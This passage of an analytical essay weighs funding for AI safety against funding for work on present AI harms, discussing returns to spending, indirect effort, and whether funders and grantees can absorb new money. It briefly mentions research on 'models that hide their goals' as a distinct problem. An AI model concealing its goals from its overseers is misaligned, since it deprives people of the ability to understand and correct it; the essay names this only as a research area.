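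Returns may also rise before they fall. Donny Feng thinks most real activities follow an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a period of rapid growth and then a plateau, and gives solar energy as an example. Early efforts can be inefficient because people are still learning. Similarly, if a lawsuit costs $2 million to take to trial, the first million may achieve nothing without the second.

Cotton-Barratt expects the opposite, that a field's earliest returns may be higher than a logarithm implies. 80,000 Hours also considers diminishing returns the norm for whole problems, though it thinks increasing returns are more likely inside an organisation. Both views could be right about AI. A field with hundreds of possible projects may have diminishing returns overall, while a legal group with three employees needs a fourth before it can take on a large case. Dividing money into many small grants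 could then leave every group too small for larger work.

Direct budgets also leave out people who help solve a problem for other reasons. 80,000 Hours uses ageing as an example, since few institutes try to prevent it but biomedical research in general contributes a great deal. Similarly, regulators and injury lawyers help reduce AI's present harms, and companies that want reliable products contribute to safety. Suppose harms work has $0.15 billion of direct funding and $0.85 billion of equally useful indirect effort. Doubling the direct funding would raise the total by only 15% and solve about a fifth as much of the problem as doubling the total would. The advantage that safety needs in S × t would fall from 12 to less than 2, unless safety also gets a lot of indirect help.

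80,000 Hours counts only direct money in F and lowers t to reflect the indirect effort. Either approach works, but doing both would count the indirect effort twice. S and F must also describe the same problem. For example, solving the problem of models that hide their goals might not prevent human extinction, and other research might, so comparing the small budget for that problem with the whole harm of extinction can exaggerate how neglected it is.

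### Whether AI safety groups can use the new money

All these estimates assume that a field can turn money into work. Coefficient Giving, the largest safety funder, describes how quickly it is trying to do so in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and in September 2026 it expected to commit over $1 billion that year. It committed $352 million in August alone. The $1 billion excludes biosecurity, which makes Manifund's $1 billion estimate for this funder's AI work more credible, though that estimate is still partly a forecast.

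Money was still a bottleneck for some applicants, even though two funding rounds were larger than expected. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in its main 2026 round after expecting to recommend $14–28 million, according to Manifund. The first round of Lightcone Commons grew from an expected $15–25 million to about $45 million. Small projects that reviewers had endorsed still went unfunded, and a fund for research on corrigibility (keeping AI systems open to human correction) supported eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

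A shortage of people limits larger grants. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is its main constraint and that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". It has cut the number of people who must approve a typical grant, and it approved the grant for Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. Faster decisions let good projects start sooner but leave less time to judge whether a project is good.

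Some other funders have very few staff. Manifund estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund will give $40 million in 2026 with about one full-time employee. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named three people on its AI resilience team, which Manifund expects to make $250 million in grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, with most of the money waiting for a tiny number of advisers. The article is a recruiting piece for Coefficient Giving, which has a reason to emphasise the shortage. If the article is right, another dollar that has to wait for those advisers does little this year, and a dollar from a donor who can find and judge projects personally does much more.

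The organisations that receive the money are also limited in how much they can put to use. Kairos, which runs several programmes, including the largest research training programme in AI safety, had only three staff in January 2026. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to spend more on computing power and on competitive salaries. Suppose a laboratory's budget rises from $10 million to $13 million, but it cannot find anyone new to hire and gives its 40 researchers a 30% raise. The raise may keep some of them from leaving for AI companies, but the laboratory does not get 30% more research. In that case t falls as F rises, and the next dollar does even less than S × t / F predicts.

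*In current EA, scalability matters* argues that donors with growing budgets should look for projects that can use large sums, even if small projects achieve more per dollar. For example, an excellent project that needs only $100,000 would leave most of a $10 million budget unspent. Coefficient Giving is trying to create more projects that can use large sums. It awarded $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and is roughly tripling its capacity. Coefficient Giving also argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them now than in two years.

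These rounds and grants are good evidence that AI safety can absorb hundreds of millions of dollars more, at least nominally. But most of the new employees have yet to produce anything, so the evidence that the last hundred million will achieve as much as the first is much weaker.

### Whether harms organisations could use more

In the 2023 survey of European groups, many feared they would have to cut their work on AI if they didn't get another grant. Such groups can use money immediately to keep their current staff. The survey predates Humanity AI's pledge, but it still suggests that groups could spend the next few million dollars without first hiring new staff.

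Much larger sums would be harder to use. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to the safety organisation Resolution would come to about $2.7 million each if it were divided among the 60 groups that the European AI & Society Fund supports. Groups used to much smaller grants would need more managers, lawyers and auditors, and some might have to compete with AI companies for technical staff. Even if one more dollar would do more for these groups than for safety today, that could stop being true long before the two budgets were equal.

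The effect of a grant also depends on the type of harm. A grant adds little to a chatbot lawsuit that injury lawyers would bring anyway, but it could pay for the case of a rejected job applicant whose claim is too small to attract them.
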